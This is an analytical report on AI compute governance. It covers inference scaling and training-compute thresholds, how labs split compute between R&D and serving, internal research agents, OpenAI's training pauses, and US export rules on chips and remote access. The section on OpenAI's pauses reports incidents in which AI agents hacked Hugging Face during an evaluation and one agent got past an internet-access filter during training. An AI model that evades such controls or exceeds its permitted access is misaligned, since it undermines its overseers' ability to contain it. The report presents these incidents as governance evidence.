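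On AISI's shorter cyber tasks, each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points, so each such gain takes twice as many extra tokens as the last. AISI's *More compute, more capability* expresses the effect as a time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take to do tasks that the model completes 80% of the time. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the time horizon of the best current models from about 2 hours to 14.

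Model improvements still mattered more than larger token budgets. In the simulated attack on the company network, GPT-4o, from August 2024, completed an average of 1.7 of the 32 steps with 10 million tokens. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, completed 9.8 with the same budget, nearly six times as many. By contrast, no model gained more than 59% from a tenfold increase in tokens. Data and methods also improved in those eighteen months, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of training compute. Newer models also gained more from additional tokens, which suggests that training and inference often complement each other.

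### The exchange rate in 2026

For training-compute thresholds, the important comparison is between models with different amounts of training. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) makes this comparison using public benchmark results. To reach 70% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the best models in one group needed 1.6 million output tokens, while those trained with about ten times as much compute needed 111,300. The paper estimates that 25 times as much inference compute (1.4 orders of magnitude) can replace a tenfold increase in training compute, although its two token counts differ by a factor of only 14. Both factors fall within the 2023 range for most language tasks.

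Ruiloba Portilla found that scores levelled off as token budgets grew, for models from every half-year of releases, and that models with more training compute scored higher at any given budget. The second finding may partly reflect release date, because models with more training compute also tend to be newer. One comparison avoids this problem, between gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released on the same day. The larger model took about nine times as much compute to train and scored higher at every budget. On a scientific coding benchmark it also gained five times as much from each additional token, although on another benchmark the smaller model gained more.

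These records cover ordinary benchmark runs, so they leave out repeated sampling with a check, which had by far the widest range in 2023. Training compute is also only an estimate for most closed models, and a token from a small model takes less arithmetic than one from a large model. The evidence is fairly good for an exchange of about one order of magnitude, but much weaker for several. Epoch AI's *Train once deploy many* likewise says the exchange works only within a limited span.

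### Ord's argument: deployment and training

Early in 2025, the Oxford researcher Toby Ord examined how inference scaling could affect AI governance (Ord 2025, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*). He started from press reports that models much larger than GPT-4 had brought only modest gains, possibly because good training text was running out. If so, developers would put more of their additional compute into inference. He considered separately what would happen if they used it to answer users and if they used it to make the next model.

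For deployment, Ord used a rule of thumb that a tenfold increase in inference is worth 0.7 of a tenfold increase in training. A model trained with 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and given 10,000 times as much inference would then perform like one trained with almost 10<sup>27</sup>. Its training compute would be below the usual thresholds, but it would be as capable as models well above them. Ruiloba Portilla's rate of 1.4 to 1 is the same ratio inverted. The two disagree about how far the rule holds, because the plateaus in Ruiloba Portilla's data suggest that a 10,000-fold increase would be unproductive for a model of that size. Ord accepted that many techniques plateau, but he expected developers to push the plateaus further out.

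Using more compute for each answer also means that a given stock of chips can produce fewer answers. If each task took a hundred times as many tokens, the example cluster's 38,600 streams would do only as much work as 386 did before. Ord inferred that a new capability would at first reach fewer people, and that stolen or published weights would be worth less because their holders would still have to pay for inference. The expense would matter little to someone with only a few important tasks. Ord estimated that a user with a single question could let the model write trillions of tokens before the cost approached that of training it.

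Ord's revised report of October 2025, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, adds that export controls on chips would probably become less effective at limiting diffusion, because inference can be spread over many data centres. This is plausible for controls that depend on finding large clusters. But his argument about weights suggests that a limit on a country's total number of chips would become more effective, because the more compute each answer needs, the fewer people a country short of chips can serve, even if it has the weights.

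The high cost per answer may not last, though estimates of how fast it is falling vary widely. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply to a later post by Ord, estimates very roughly that the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability falls five- to tenfold each year. At that rate, a capability that was a hundred times too expensive for wide use would become affordable in two to three years. Ruiloba Portilla calculated a median fall of 73-fold a year in the cost of running a set of benchmarks, but other ways of averaging his data gave 27-fold and 32,000-fold.

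When a developer spends inference inside training, the improvement ends up in the weights. Ord's example is AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that taught itself the board game Go. A neural network proposed moves, and a tree search ran the network thousands of times before selecting one. The search played better than the network alone, so DeepMind trained the network to predict the moves selected by the search and the winner of each game. It then ran the search with the improved network, repeating the cycle every 25,000 games. After 40 days, the program was rated 5,185 with search, while the best human players were rated in the low 3,000s. The network alone had reached 3,055, about the level of a professional, so much of the program's strength still depended on search.

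A language model improved in this way could give better answers without using more compute for each one, so its developer could offer the gain to every user at once. The inference used to improve it would count as training compute and could take the model over a threshold. But according to Ord, the EU's duties apply only when a company places the model on the market. A laboratory could go through several cycles of improvement before anyone outside knew how capable its models had become.

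Ord was unsure whether the cycle would work for language models, and noted that no laboratory had been seen to use it successfully. Many language tasks have no clear test of success like the rules that determine the winner in Go. Ruiloba Portilla points out that developers now train smaller models on more data than would minimise training compute, which makes inference cheaper. Cheaper inference would help with such a cycle, but a company that only wanted to serve customers cheaply would also train its models this way.

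### Inference within reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning already uses inference to improve a model's weights, because the model learns from attempts it generates. This stage took little compute for DeepSeek-R1, but Ord cites a report that xAI later used roughly as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as on pre-training.

The formulas from the previous section give a rough estimate of how much of this work is inference. Generating a token takes 2N FLOP and training on it takes 6N, so if the developer trains once on every token, generation accounts for a quarter of the arithmetic. It accounts for a larger share of chip time because chips run at lower utilisation when generating. At 40% utilisation for training and 10% for generation, generating the attempts takes 57% of the time. If larger batches raise utilisation for generation to 20%, the share falls to 40%. If the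 developer discards half of the attempts without training on them, the share rises to 73% at 10% utilisation and 57% at 20%.

This supports the warning from Somala and IFP that a chip suited to serving also helps its buyer train models, because H20s could generate attempts while faster chips updated the weights. The H20s' advantage would be greatest with long attempts and smaller with short ones, which the developer can run in large batches because no user is waiting.

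It is less certain how much reinforcement learning achieves for its compute. Ord compared the two halves of a chart that OpenAI published with o1. Using 100 times as much compute for inference raised the score on a mathematics test from about 20% to 80%, while using 100 times as much for reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%. He concluded that matching the gain from 100 times as much inference would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. Epoch AI replied that the chart has few points and no numbers on its compute axis, and that algorithms have probably improved since. But it agreed with Ord that reinforcement learning helps largely by letting models make productive use of longer outputs, so a developer who invests in it will usually need more compute for serving too.

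### Training-compute thresholds as a first filter

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP poses systemic risk, which brings duties to evaluate the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) explained that the Act can also cover a model because of its evaluated capabilities or by a decision of the European Commission. Caputo expected the compute threshold to matter more than the word "presumption" suggests, because regulators cannot examine every model and need some way to choose which ones to examine. He also doubted that the threshold would capture the gains from reasoning, unless regulators read the Act's reference to cumulative training compute very broadly.

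Whether a model exceeds a threshold can depend on which compute regulators count. The earlier estimate for DeepSeek's V4-Pro, 9.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP before reinforcement learning, is 3% below the EU threshold. Ord is confident that inference used in training counts towards the total. If he is right, the compute used to generate attempts during reinforcement learning could be enough to bring the model within the presumption.

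During 2025, Ord softened his view of how seriously inference scaling threatens training-compute thresholds. He first argued that it could break them, but later wrote that it "complicates" them and saw no need to abandon them, since models with large training runs also benefit from more inference and will probably remain the most capable. The experiments mostly support his later view. Models with more training generally scored higher at the same inference budget, and ordinary reasoning made up for about a tenfold difference in training. A regulator could allow for that by setting the threshold ten times lower, but would then have to examine many more models.

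The case for training compute thresholds is weaker for tasks whose solutions are easy to check. The 2023 work estimated that extra inference could reduce the training compute needed for such tasks by a factor of 1,000 or more, and no recent study has tested that range on current models. Software and cybersecurity tasks are often easy to check, and AISI's results on cyber tasks were still improving at very large inference budgets. Thresholds are therefore least reliable for some of the capabilities that most worry governments.

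Ord considered a second, lower threshold of perhaps 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP for models trained to use a lot of inference, but he noted that it would make the rules more complex. The lower threshold might also cover most models trained with more than 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, since developers now commonly train models to reason. Counting inference compute would raise a different problem, because the total depends on what each user does after release.

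A threshold used as a first filter only has to select models for closer testing. Those tests need large inference budgets, and Ord notes that the EU's code of practice requires developers to take inference compute into account. A test that allowed only 2.5 million tokens per task would put the time horizon of the best current models on cyber tasks at about two hours, but the same models reach 14 hours with 50 million tokens.

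## Laboratories' figures on the division of compute and on research agents

A training-compute threshold applies to the operations used to train one model. The model's developer will also have used compute on trial runs, on generating training data and on models it never released. Research agents, which are copies of a model that use tools to do research or engineering, now use compute too. Few companies publish how they divide their chips among these uses, so most of the figures come from leaked accounts, stock-market filings and the laboratories' own posts.

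### Final training runs and other research

The usual starting point is Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024, which draws on press reports about documents OpenAI shared with investors that September. The reports listed $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research compute. The research figure covered only one year's instalment of a cost that OpenAI spread over several years in its accounts. Epoch assumed two instalments, which brings research compute to $2 billion and all research and development (R&D) compute, including training, to $5 billion.

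Epoch then estimated the cost of the final training runs for models that OpenAI released or announced between spring 2024 and spring 2025. For GPT-4.5, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. For most of the other models, it converted estimates of FLOP into chip-hours. The final runs came to about $500 million, a tenth of spending on R&D compute.

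The assumption about instalments makes little difference, since one instalment would raise the share to 12% and three would lower it to 8%. The documents are a bigger weakness, because they relied on projections for the last quarter of 2024 and their inference figure probably leaves out what Microsoft spent running OpenAI's models in its own products.

Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their R&D compute spending when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared a year of each company's spending with the estimated cost of training the models it released a quarter later. Final runs accounted for 22.6% of MiniMax's $141 million and 12.3% of Z.ai's $216 million. The MiniMax share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost from $5 million to $51 million.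 Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to 12.2%. These are shares of spending rather than computation, and experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs. If experiments at OpenAI were half as efficient as final runs, final runs would account for about 18% of its R&D FLOP.

Denain and Wu also asked whether companies behind the frontier can skip many experiments because the leaders have already found out what works. Such companies would spend a larger share of their compute on final runs. MiniMax fits this prediction but Z.ai does not, and three companies are too few to settle the question. If the idea is right, a company catching up can do more with a limited stock of chips than the leader could have with the same stock.

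### R&D compute and serving

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), the successor to its 2024 estimate, found that OpenAI divided its compute roughly evenly between R&D and inference in 2025. Audited accounts are consistent with this. The journalist Ed Zitron first shared them with the Financial Times, according to The Energy Mag's *OpenAI's Spending Reportedly Hit $34 Billion in 2025 as AI Race Intensified* (2026). TechSpot reports that $10.59 billion of OpenAI's R&D spending went to Microsoft and that its cost of revenue was $7.5 billion. If the first amount was all for compute and the second all for inference, serving took 41% of the combined total, though neither assumption is likely to be exactly true.

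Epoch AI had only press reports for Anthropic in 2025 and called its estimates somewhat speculative. Better figures came in October 2026, when Anthropic filed its S-1, the prospectus a company submits to US regulators before selling shares to the public. The 2026 amounts in the table come from Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, and the rest come from Epoch. The percentages are calculated from the amounts.

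| Developer and period | R&D compute | Serving | Serving as a share of the total | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 26% | Investor documents, partly projections |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 40% | Press reports |
| Anthropic, January to June 2026 | At least $5.9 billion | $2.4 to $3.0 billion | 27 to 34% | S-1; the range depends on free use |
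| MiniMax, January to September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 21% | Listing documents |
| Z.ai, January to June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 5% | Listing documents |

Anthropic's R&D figure for 2026 includes running Claude, its family of models, for its own staff. The company does not disclose how much went to training, experiments or agents, and it describes its compute as one resource shared by all workloads.

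Between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, Anthropic's revenue grew fourteenfold, but paying customers' share of its compute fell from 44% to 27%. Anthropic kept about two-thirds of its compute for R&D and internal use, even though it told investors that demand had consistently exceeded the compute it had available. More efficient serving explains part of the fall in customers' share, but the figures still give some reason to doubt that a laboratory short of chips would cut research before it cut service to customers.

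### Small experiments under a limit on one run

Suppose a rule caps every training run at 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. A developer has a thousand research agents each test a different idea for making training more efficient, using 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP to train a small model. Each test uses a thousandth of the limit, and together they use as much compute as one permitted run. If ten ideas work, and each reduces the compute needed for a given performance by 10%, a new run at the limit will perform as well as one that would previously have needed 2.9 times as much compute.

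This assumes that the ten gains multiply and that they hold at full size. Some ideas that work on small models will fail on large ones, so developers also run experiments at larger scales before committing to a final run. These larger experiments can also stay under the limit.

A large laboratory has enough compute for much bigger experiments than these. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* explains that Epoch estimated OpenAI's capacity, in H100 equivalents, from the electrical power the company disclosed. The estimate for the end of 2025 is 1.74 million, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. If half of these were used for R&D, and a tenth of those for final training runs, about 780,000 would be left for other R&D. At 20% utilisation, they could perform 1.2 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP in 90 days, enough for 120 training runs at the EU's threshold. Agents and data generation would need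 some of this compute, but a quarter of it would still allow 30 such runs.

The size of the final training run also doesn't reliably predict how good the next model will be. OpenAI had raised training compute about a hundredfold with each whole-numbered generation of GPT, but Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5.

A limit on a developer's total chips would restrict small experiments, because a thousand of them take at least as many chip-hours as one run that uses the same total compute. A rule could also apply to the total compute a developer uses for research, but someone would have to decide which work counts as research.

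### Research agents at Anthropic and OpenAI

On 17 September 2026, Anthropic published figures on its agents. In August, about 30,000 of them were doing research and engineering on its most-used internal platform at any one time, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. The company's monitoring software analysed more than a billion decisions by agents that month, or about one every 80 seconds for each agent.

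Running this many agents probably takes only a small part of Anthropic's compute. With the example model used earlier to calculate how many copies a cluster can run, 30,000 continuous streams would need about 6,100 H100s with short contexts and about 25,000 with contexts of 32,000 tokens. Epoch estimates that Anthropic had the equivalent of 1.19 million H100s at the end of 2025, so the agents would take between 0.5% and 2% of its compute. Anthropic does not disclose the size of its models. If they have five times as many active weights as the example, the range would be roughly 2.5% to 10%. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario of rapid AI progress, projects a similar division at a future leading company, with 5 to 10% of compute for running research AIs, 35% for their experiments and 20% for generating training data.

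Anthropic also reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI R&D, up from less than 1% in February. The term comes from a scale that Epoch AI developed, which runs from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, or "leads", it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a human supervises. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and Anthropic found no area of its R&D at AL5, so about two-thirds of the work was at AL3.

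All of these figures are self-reported. Anthropic rated the work from internal records such as Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* lists the company's own caveats, which include the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to evaluate work done by AI. The index also measures who does the work, not how fast research advances. If agents make minor analyses take almost no effort, staff will order many that they would never have done themselves, and the share led by Claude will rise even if the next model arrives no sooner.

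The same problem affects Anthropic's statement that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its codebase in September. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* reports that the statement appears in an amended S-1. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in these claims. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as making AI that improves AI the core of the business plan. Investors who believe this would value the shares more highly, though a company that misleads investors risks legal trouble.

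Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) accepts that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI speeds up AI development. One of its examples is CORE-Bench, in which a model has to reproduce a published paper's results using the paper's code and data. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly reached the maximum score fifteen months later. But in these tasks, someone else has already chosen the question and found a method that works.

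OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". Its post, *Research acceleration*, defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People direct the work and set the research priorities. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, September 2026) reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful agent tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range. A system that often needs help can still save a researcher time, but each researcher can supervise only a limited number of them.

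The independent evidence is much less favourable, though there is little of it. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Repeating one case with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced a similar result. Two cases cannot establish a failure rate, and newer models have come out since. But the cases are consistent with the laboratories' own definitions, in which people still choose the questions and supervise the work.

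### What limits the gain

Some research tasks have to wait for others. An agent cannot analyse an experiment that has not finished, and a trial that takes two weeks on a given set of chips takes two weeks however quickly an agent wrote its code. Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, gives the effect on the whole. If a share p of the time goes on work that becomes s times as fast, and the rest is unchanged, the whole process becomes faster by this factor:

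speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

| Share of the time affected | Speed-up if that work becomes 10 times as fast | Speed-up if that work takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 26% | 1.3 | 1.35 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10 |

The first row shows why a large number of agents can produce a modest gain. It is not an estimate for Anthropic, because Anthropic's 26% is a share of R&D work rather than of the time between one model and the next. The row also leaves out any benefit from work where Claude collaborates.

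Human review is already a constraint. According to The Decoder, Anthropic reports that reviewing code has become its new bottleneck. At the end of September, the company had nearly six agents for each of its roughly 5,300 employees, many of whom worked outside research. Anthropic has automated most of the monitoring of how agents behave. Software checks every action before it takes effect and blocks about one in 47,000. A second system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people look at only about 50 of the most serious cases. The two cases studied by Kirgis and colleagues suggest that it is harder to automate checking whether a research result is true and worth building on.

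Agents also need compute for their experiments, and the capacity to run agents appears to be growing faster than the compute available for everything else. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that agentic inference capacity had grown 4.6-fold in a year, against 2.6-fold for 8-bit compute. If this continues, a laboratory will find it easier to add agents than to give each one enough compute for useful experiments.

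These limits affect whether each model could speed up research enough to bring the next one sooner. Suppose each better model doubles the amount of research done per month, and each improvement of the same size takes k times as much research as the last. If k is less than 2, each improvement takes less time than the one before, but if k is greater than 2, each takes longer even though the agents keep getting better.

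A shortage of compute makes the condition harder to meet. If agents and experimental compute contribute equally, so that research output grows with the square root of each, doubling the agents' work without adding chips multiplies output by only 1.4. The process would then speed up only if k were below 1.4. A cap on a laboratory's chips could therefore slow this feedback even if the cap were too loose to prevent any single training run.

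The figures on who does the work do not provide a value for k. The value is also hard to infer from the pace of Anthropic's new models, because the company's supply of chips has changed. Anthropic spent $14.4 billion more on compute and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2026 than in the same period a year earlier, an increase of 329%. If its models improved faster in that period, the additional compute may explain much of the acceleration.

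### OpenAI's pause of training, evaluation and tool use

OpenAI has paused work on its models at least twice, with different scopes. *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* (Ghaffary, Bloomberg) reports that OpenAI's early September post on automating research mentioned pausing some training after finding that its models had hacked the AI company Hugging Face. *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, August 2026) describes a two-week pause of reinforcement learning intended to prepare OpenAI's latest models for release.

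The second pause, later in September, was broader. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got past a filter on its internet access and sent queries to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then said it would pause all other "training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India (September 2026) in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. The Associated Press (September 2026), in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...*, instead linked the decision to incidents over the summer. Both headlines mention only training, but the pause OpenAI described also covered evaluation and inference.

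How much a pause on training alone would have stopped depends on what counts as training. If the pause had covered only final training runs, it would have stopped about 7% of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024, based on Epoch's figures. Experiments, agents and serving could have continued and used the freed chips. If it had covered every run that changes a model's weights, small experiments would have stopped too. Agents could still have written code, analysed earlier results, generated training data and prepared the next experiments, so OpenAI would have had tested code and data ready when training resumed.

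Evaluations would also have continued under either definition. The testing organisation METR found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that the agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation. Nobody was training them at the time, so a pause on training would not have prevented a similar attack. The incident of 20 September happened during training, but the agent was doing inference with tools, which is how reinforcement learning produces the attempts it learns from.

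Even the broader pause had gaps if read literally. It covered only OpenAI's most capable models, so agents could have kept working with older ones. It did not cover inference without tools, such as writing text for a later training run. The wording also leaves it unclear whether a customer's use of a model with tools counted. These gaps may have mattered little to OpenAI, which wanted to contain its agents and slowed research only as a side effect. They would matter more to a government that used the same wording to delay the next model.

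OpenAI also decided for itself what "most capable" and "defined broadly" meant, and said it would resume training once it was confident it had additional safeguards. An outsider who knew only how many chips the company had could not have checked whether it was keeping to the pause, because the same chips can run research agents or serve customers.

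## What the export rules on chips and rented compute say about training and serving

US export rules on AI chips also depend on what an outsider can measure, such as a chip's speed or the number of chips in a shipment. None of the rules BIS has issued since 2022 sets separate limits for training and serving. They still affect the two uses differently, because each rule is based on a particular property of the hardware and applies to particular buyers.

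### Limits on chips, 2022 to 2026

In October 2022, BIS restricted a chip for China only if it had a TPP of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 GB per second or more. The data-rate threshold fit a concern about large training runs, which need fast links between chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, which kept the H100's arithmetic speed but had slower links. Nvidia could sell it in China because it stayed below the data-rate threshold, even though its TPP of 15,832 was more than three times the TPP threshold. The rule therefore did not prevent DeepSeek from training V3 on H800s or from later serving V3 and R1 on them.

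The 2022 package also restricted any item under US export jurisdiction that a buyer would use for a supercomputer in China, according to Mondaq's *Expanded Export Controls On Doing Business With China*. BIS defines a supercomputer by how much arithmetic it can do within a given physical space, so a cluster built for serving can qualify just as one built for training can. IFP used this definition to estimate that a Chinese cluster could contain about 2,700 H20s.

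The Bureau of Industry and Security dropped its limit on chips' link speed in October 2023. According to Mondaq, it kept the limit on arithmetic performance and added one on performance density, which is a chip's total processing performance divided by its area. Without the density limit, a buyer could have combined many small chips to match a few restricted ones. The bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) gives China's military modernisation as the reason for the changes, which took effect on 17 November 2023.

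The new limits stopped sales of the H800, but neither measured memory. For a chip with the H20's density, controls began at a TPP of 2,400, and Nvidia gave the H20 a TPP of 2,368. The 2023 rule therefore restricted training much more than serving, for which the H20 is well suited.

The same rule also required suppliers to get a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if the chips were "for an entity" with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or any of the 22 countries (including China, Russia and Iran) under a US arms embargo. This section calls these entities restricted-country companies. BIS did not explain whether a chip was "for" a company that only rented time on it.

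The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was much broader. It divided the world into tiers. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* describes how the treatment of the middle tier depended on whether a country had used up its quota of total processing performance (TPP). Orders totaling up to 26.9 million TPP per customer per year, or about 1,700 H100s, were exempt. A national quota like this limits training, serving and research together.

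The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* treated rented compute differently, because it also restricted exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models. A company whose customer trained a model on its chips was supposed to ask whether the customer intended to export the model. If so, the company had to apply for any licence required or tell the customer to do so. This duty concerned the weights that training produces. A customer who rented chips to serve a model it already had would not have created any new weights to export.

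When BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, it also issued guidance on supplying chips to companies that train models for customers headquartered in China. Suppliers might need a licence if they knew that the model would support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The guidance was about training, and its condition was hard to apply because suppliers would have to know how others would use a model before it was trained.

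By then, the government had also restricted the H20. In April 2025, Nvidia told investors that it needed a licence to sell China the H20 or any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, link speed or a combination of the two. Officials said they were concerned about Chinese supercomputers. The restriction was close to what IFP wanted, because it covered memory bandwidth, which makes the H20 good at serving. It was effectively a ban for only a few months. Nvidia said in July that officials had promised to grant licences, and in August it agreed to pay the government 15% of its revenue from the sales.

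The next change eased exports of a much better chip, the H200. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published on 15 January, replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB per second. The H200 is well within both limits. Because it is far better than the H100 at serving some large models quickly, the new policy could give China a large amount of serving capacity.

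The policy attached three main conditions:

- Exports of a chip to China may not exceed 50% of the volume sold in the United States.
- An independent laboratory must test the chips before they go to China.
- The buyer must have checks to prevent unauthorised remote use.

The volume cap restricts training and serving together, like the Diffusion Rule's quotas. The third condition applies to people who access the buyer's chips remotely. Without it, a licensed company could rent the chips to a company that BIS would have refused. The condition does not limit how many authorised users the buyer may serve.

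### Renting chips before November 2026

These rules applied to shipments of chips. BIS had advised in January 2009 that providing computing capacity was outside its export regulations, and confirmed this in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

BIS took a similar view of software. If a company hosted a program on an American server and let foreign users run it remotely, it was not exporting as long as the users could not download the program or obtain its code, a licence key or controlled technology. An ordinary API fits this description well, because its users never obtain the weights.

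A Chinese company that could not buy H100s could therefore rent them abroad. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) confirms that companies from restricted countries did this, partly in Southeast Asia. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) links this to rising chip imports in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand, where companies built data centres to rent compute to Chinese customers. It adds that buyers probably also smuggled some of those chips into China, so the import figures don't show how much capacity went to rentals.

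A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would extend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the basis for BIS's powers, to the use of controlled technology over a network. BIS supported the bill, and the House of Representatives passed it by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026. According to WilmerHale, it had not become law as of 18 November 2026. It will lapse if the Senate does not pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

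### The remote access rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released the remote access rule on 16 November 2026 without waiting for the bill. The rule took effect three days later, when the Federal Register published it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that BIS will accept comments until 19 January 2027. The BIS press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it. WilmerHale reads this as a sign that government agencies disagreed about whether to issue the rule at all.

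The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is not entirely consistent about its purpose. Its opening summary mentions only companies using American chips to train advanced models, but its background section refers to computing power for "training or running of advanced SI models". (SI stands for "super intelligence", which an executive order has substituted for "artificial intelligence" in government documents.) The licence requirement applies to access to computing power whatever the customer does with it.

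A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips, or servers containing them, to a data centre abroad if it knows that the data centre gives or will give restricted-country companies access to more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP, the computing power of 758 H100s. Knowledge includes being aware of a high probability that the data centre does or will do so. The requirement applies to chips above the performance limits in BIS's control list. If those limits remain as BIS set them in 2023, the H20 does not count towards the total, even if it is useful for serving.

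BIS counts access at one data centre or across several that operate as a single pool. Morrison Foerster describes such pooled centres as facilities that use a network to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data. A digital connection is enough, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by moving some of its chips to another building and connecting them over the internet.

Access may be "to or for" a restricted-country company even when the customer is someone else. In the preamble, the explanatory text before the regulation, BIS applies this phrase to an outside customer that is "in turn training SI models for" such a company, taking part in that training, or "providing SI models to a D:5 company". (Group D:5 is BIS's list of embargoed countries.) Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes the passage and concludes that suppliers must investigate customers more thoroughly.

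Other law firms also read the rule as covering these intermediaries, though their summaries differ in scope. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) mentions customers that train or provide models for restricted-country companies. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) includes remote access used to train models that restricted-country companies later receive. Under Jones Day's wording, all the rented compute used to train a general-purpose model could count once a Chinese company became a customer. But BIS wrote of training "for" such a company, which more naturally means training a model the company commissioned.

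The licence requirement can also apply to chips already installed. If a foreign data centre starts providing access above the limit, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer within the country, which requires a licence. This applies to whoever owns or operates the chips, even if they had no part in importing them. WilmerHale notes no exception for data centres abroad run by American companies. Suppliers that ship chips without a licence must generally warn the recipient about these conditions.

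To show that it did not know of a prohibited use, a supplier has to obtain the data centre's checks on its customers. These must cover whether the customers are directly or indirectly owned or controlled from restricted countries. If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knew, unless the supplier resolves the problem before shipping. The supplier can know who the customers are without knowing what they are running, and the rule does not require it to find out.

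These checks are broader than the limit itself. The limit depends on where a company or its ultimate parent is headquartered, while the checks also include control by people in a restricted country. The checks might therefore cover a company that Chinese investors control but that has no parent company in China, even though the limit doesn't clearly apply to it. Holland & Knight thinks BIS is treating control as part of what makes a company an ultimate parent. According to the National Law Review, BIS wants to prevent companies from escaping the rule through restructuring or spin-offs.

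A data centre that was already providing "significant" computing power to restricted-country companies must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, to continue doing so, or it may face future export restrictions. WilmerHale points out that the rule does not define "significant", although BIS probably means the 12,000,000 limit. The rule also does not identify the existing prohibition from which the licence would exempt the data centre.

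**Recommender systems.** A data centre does not need a licence if the access is only for "commercial recommender systems" and a report is filed with BIS. These systems rank, filter or suggest products or content, and online shops and social networks use them on a large scale. BIS exempts them because it considers them less of a threat to national security. WilmerHale notes that the definition leaves out any system designed or used to generate new content. Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) also describes the definition as excluding systems that incorporate generative models.

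This exemption is the only part of the rule that treats some workloads differently from others. It depends on the application, so training and running a qualifying recommender could both be exempt, while a chatbot would not be. It also requires the data centre to know what its customer is running. A customer with 10,000 chips for recommendations could switch them to a language model overnight without changing the number of chips. Some systems are also hard to classify, such as a shopping site that might use a language model only to rank products, without showing users any text the model writes.

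BIS will decide licence applications case by case, with no presumption of approval or denial, and no licence exceptions apply unless it provides them. It may write to individual companies to require licences for particular items. It also threatens to restrict trade with countries that tolerate evasion, which gives their governments a reason to supervise their data centres.

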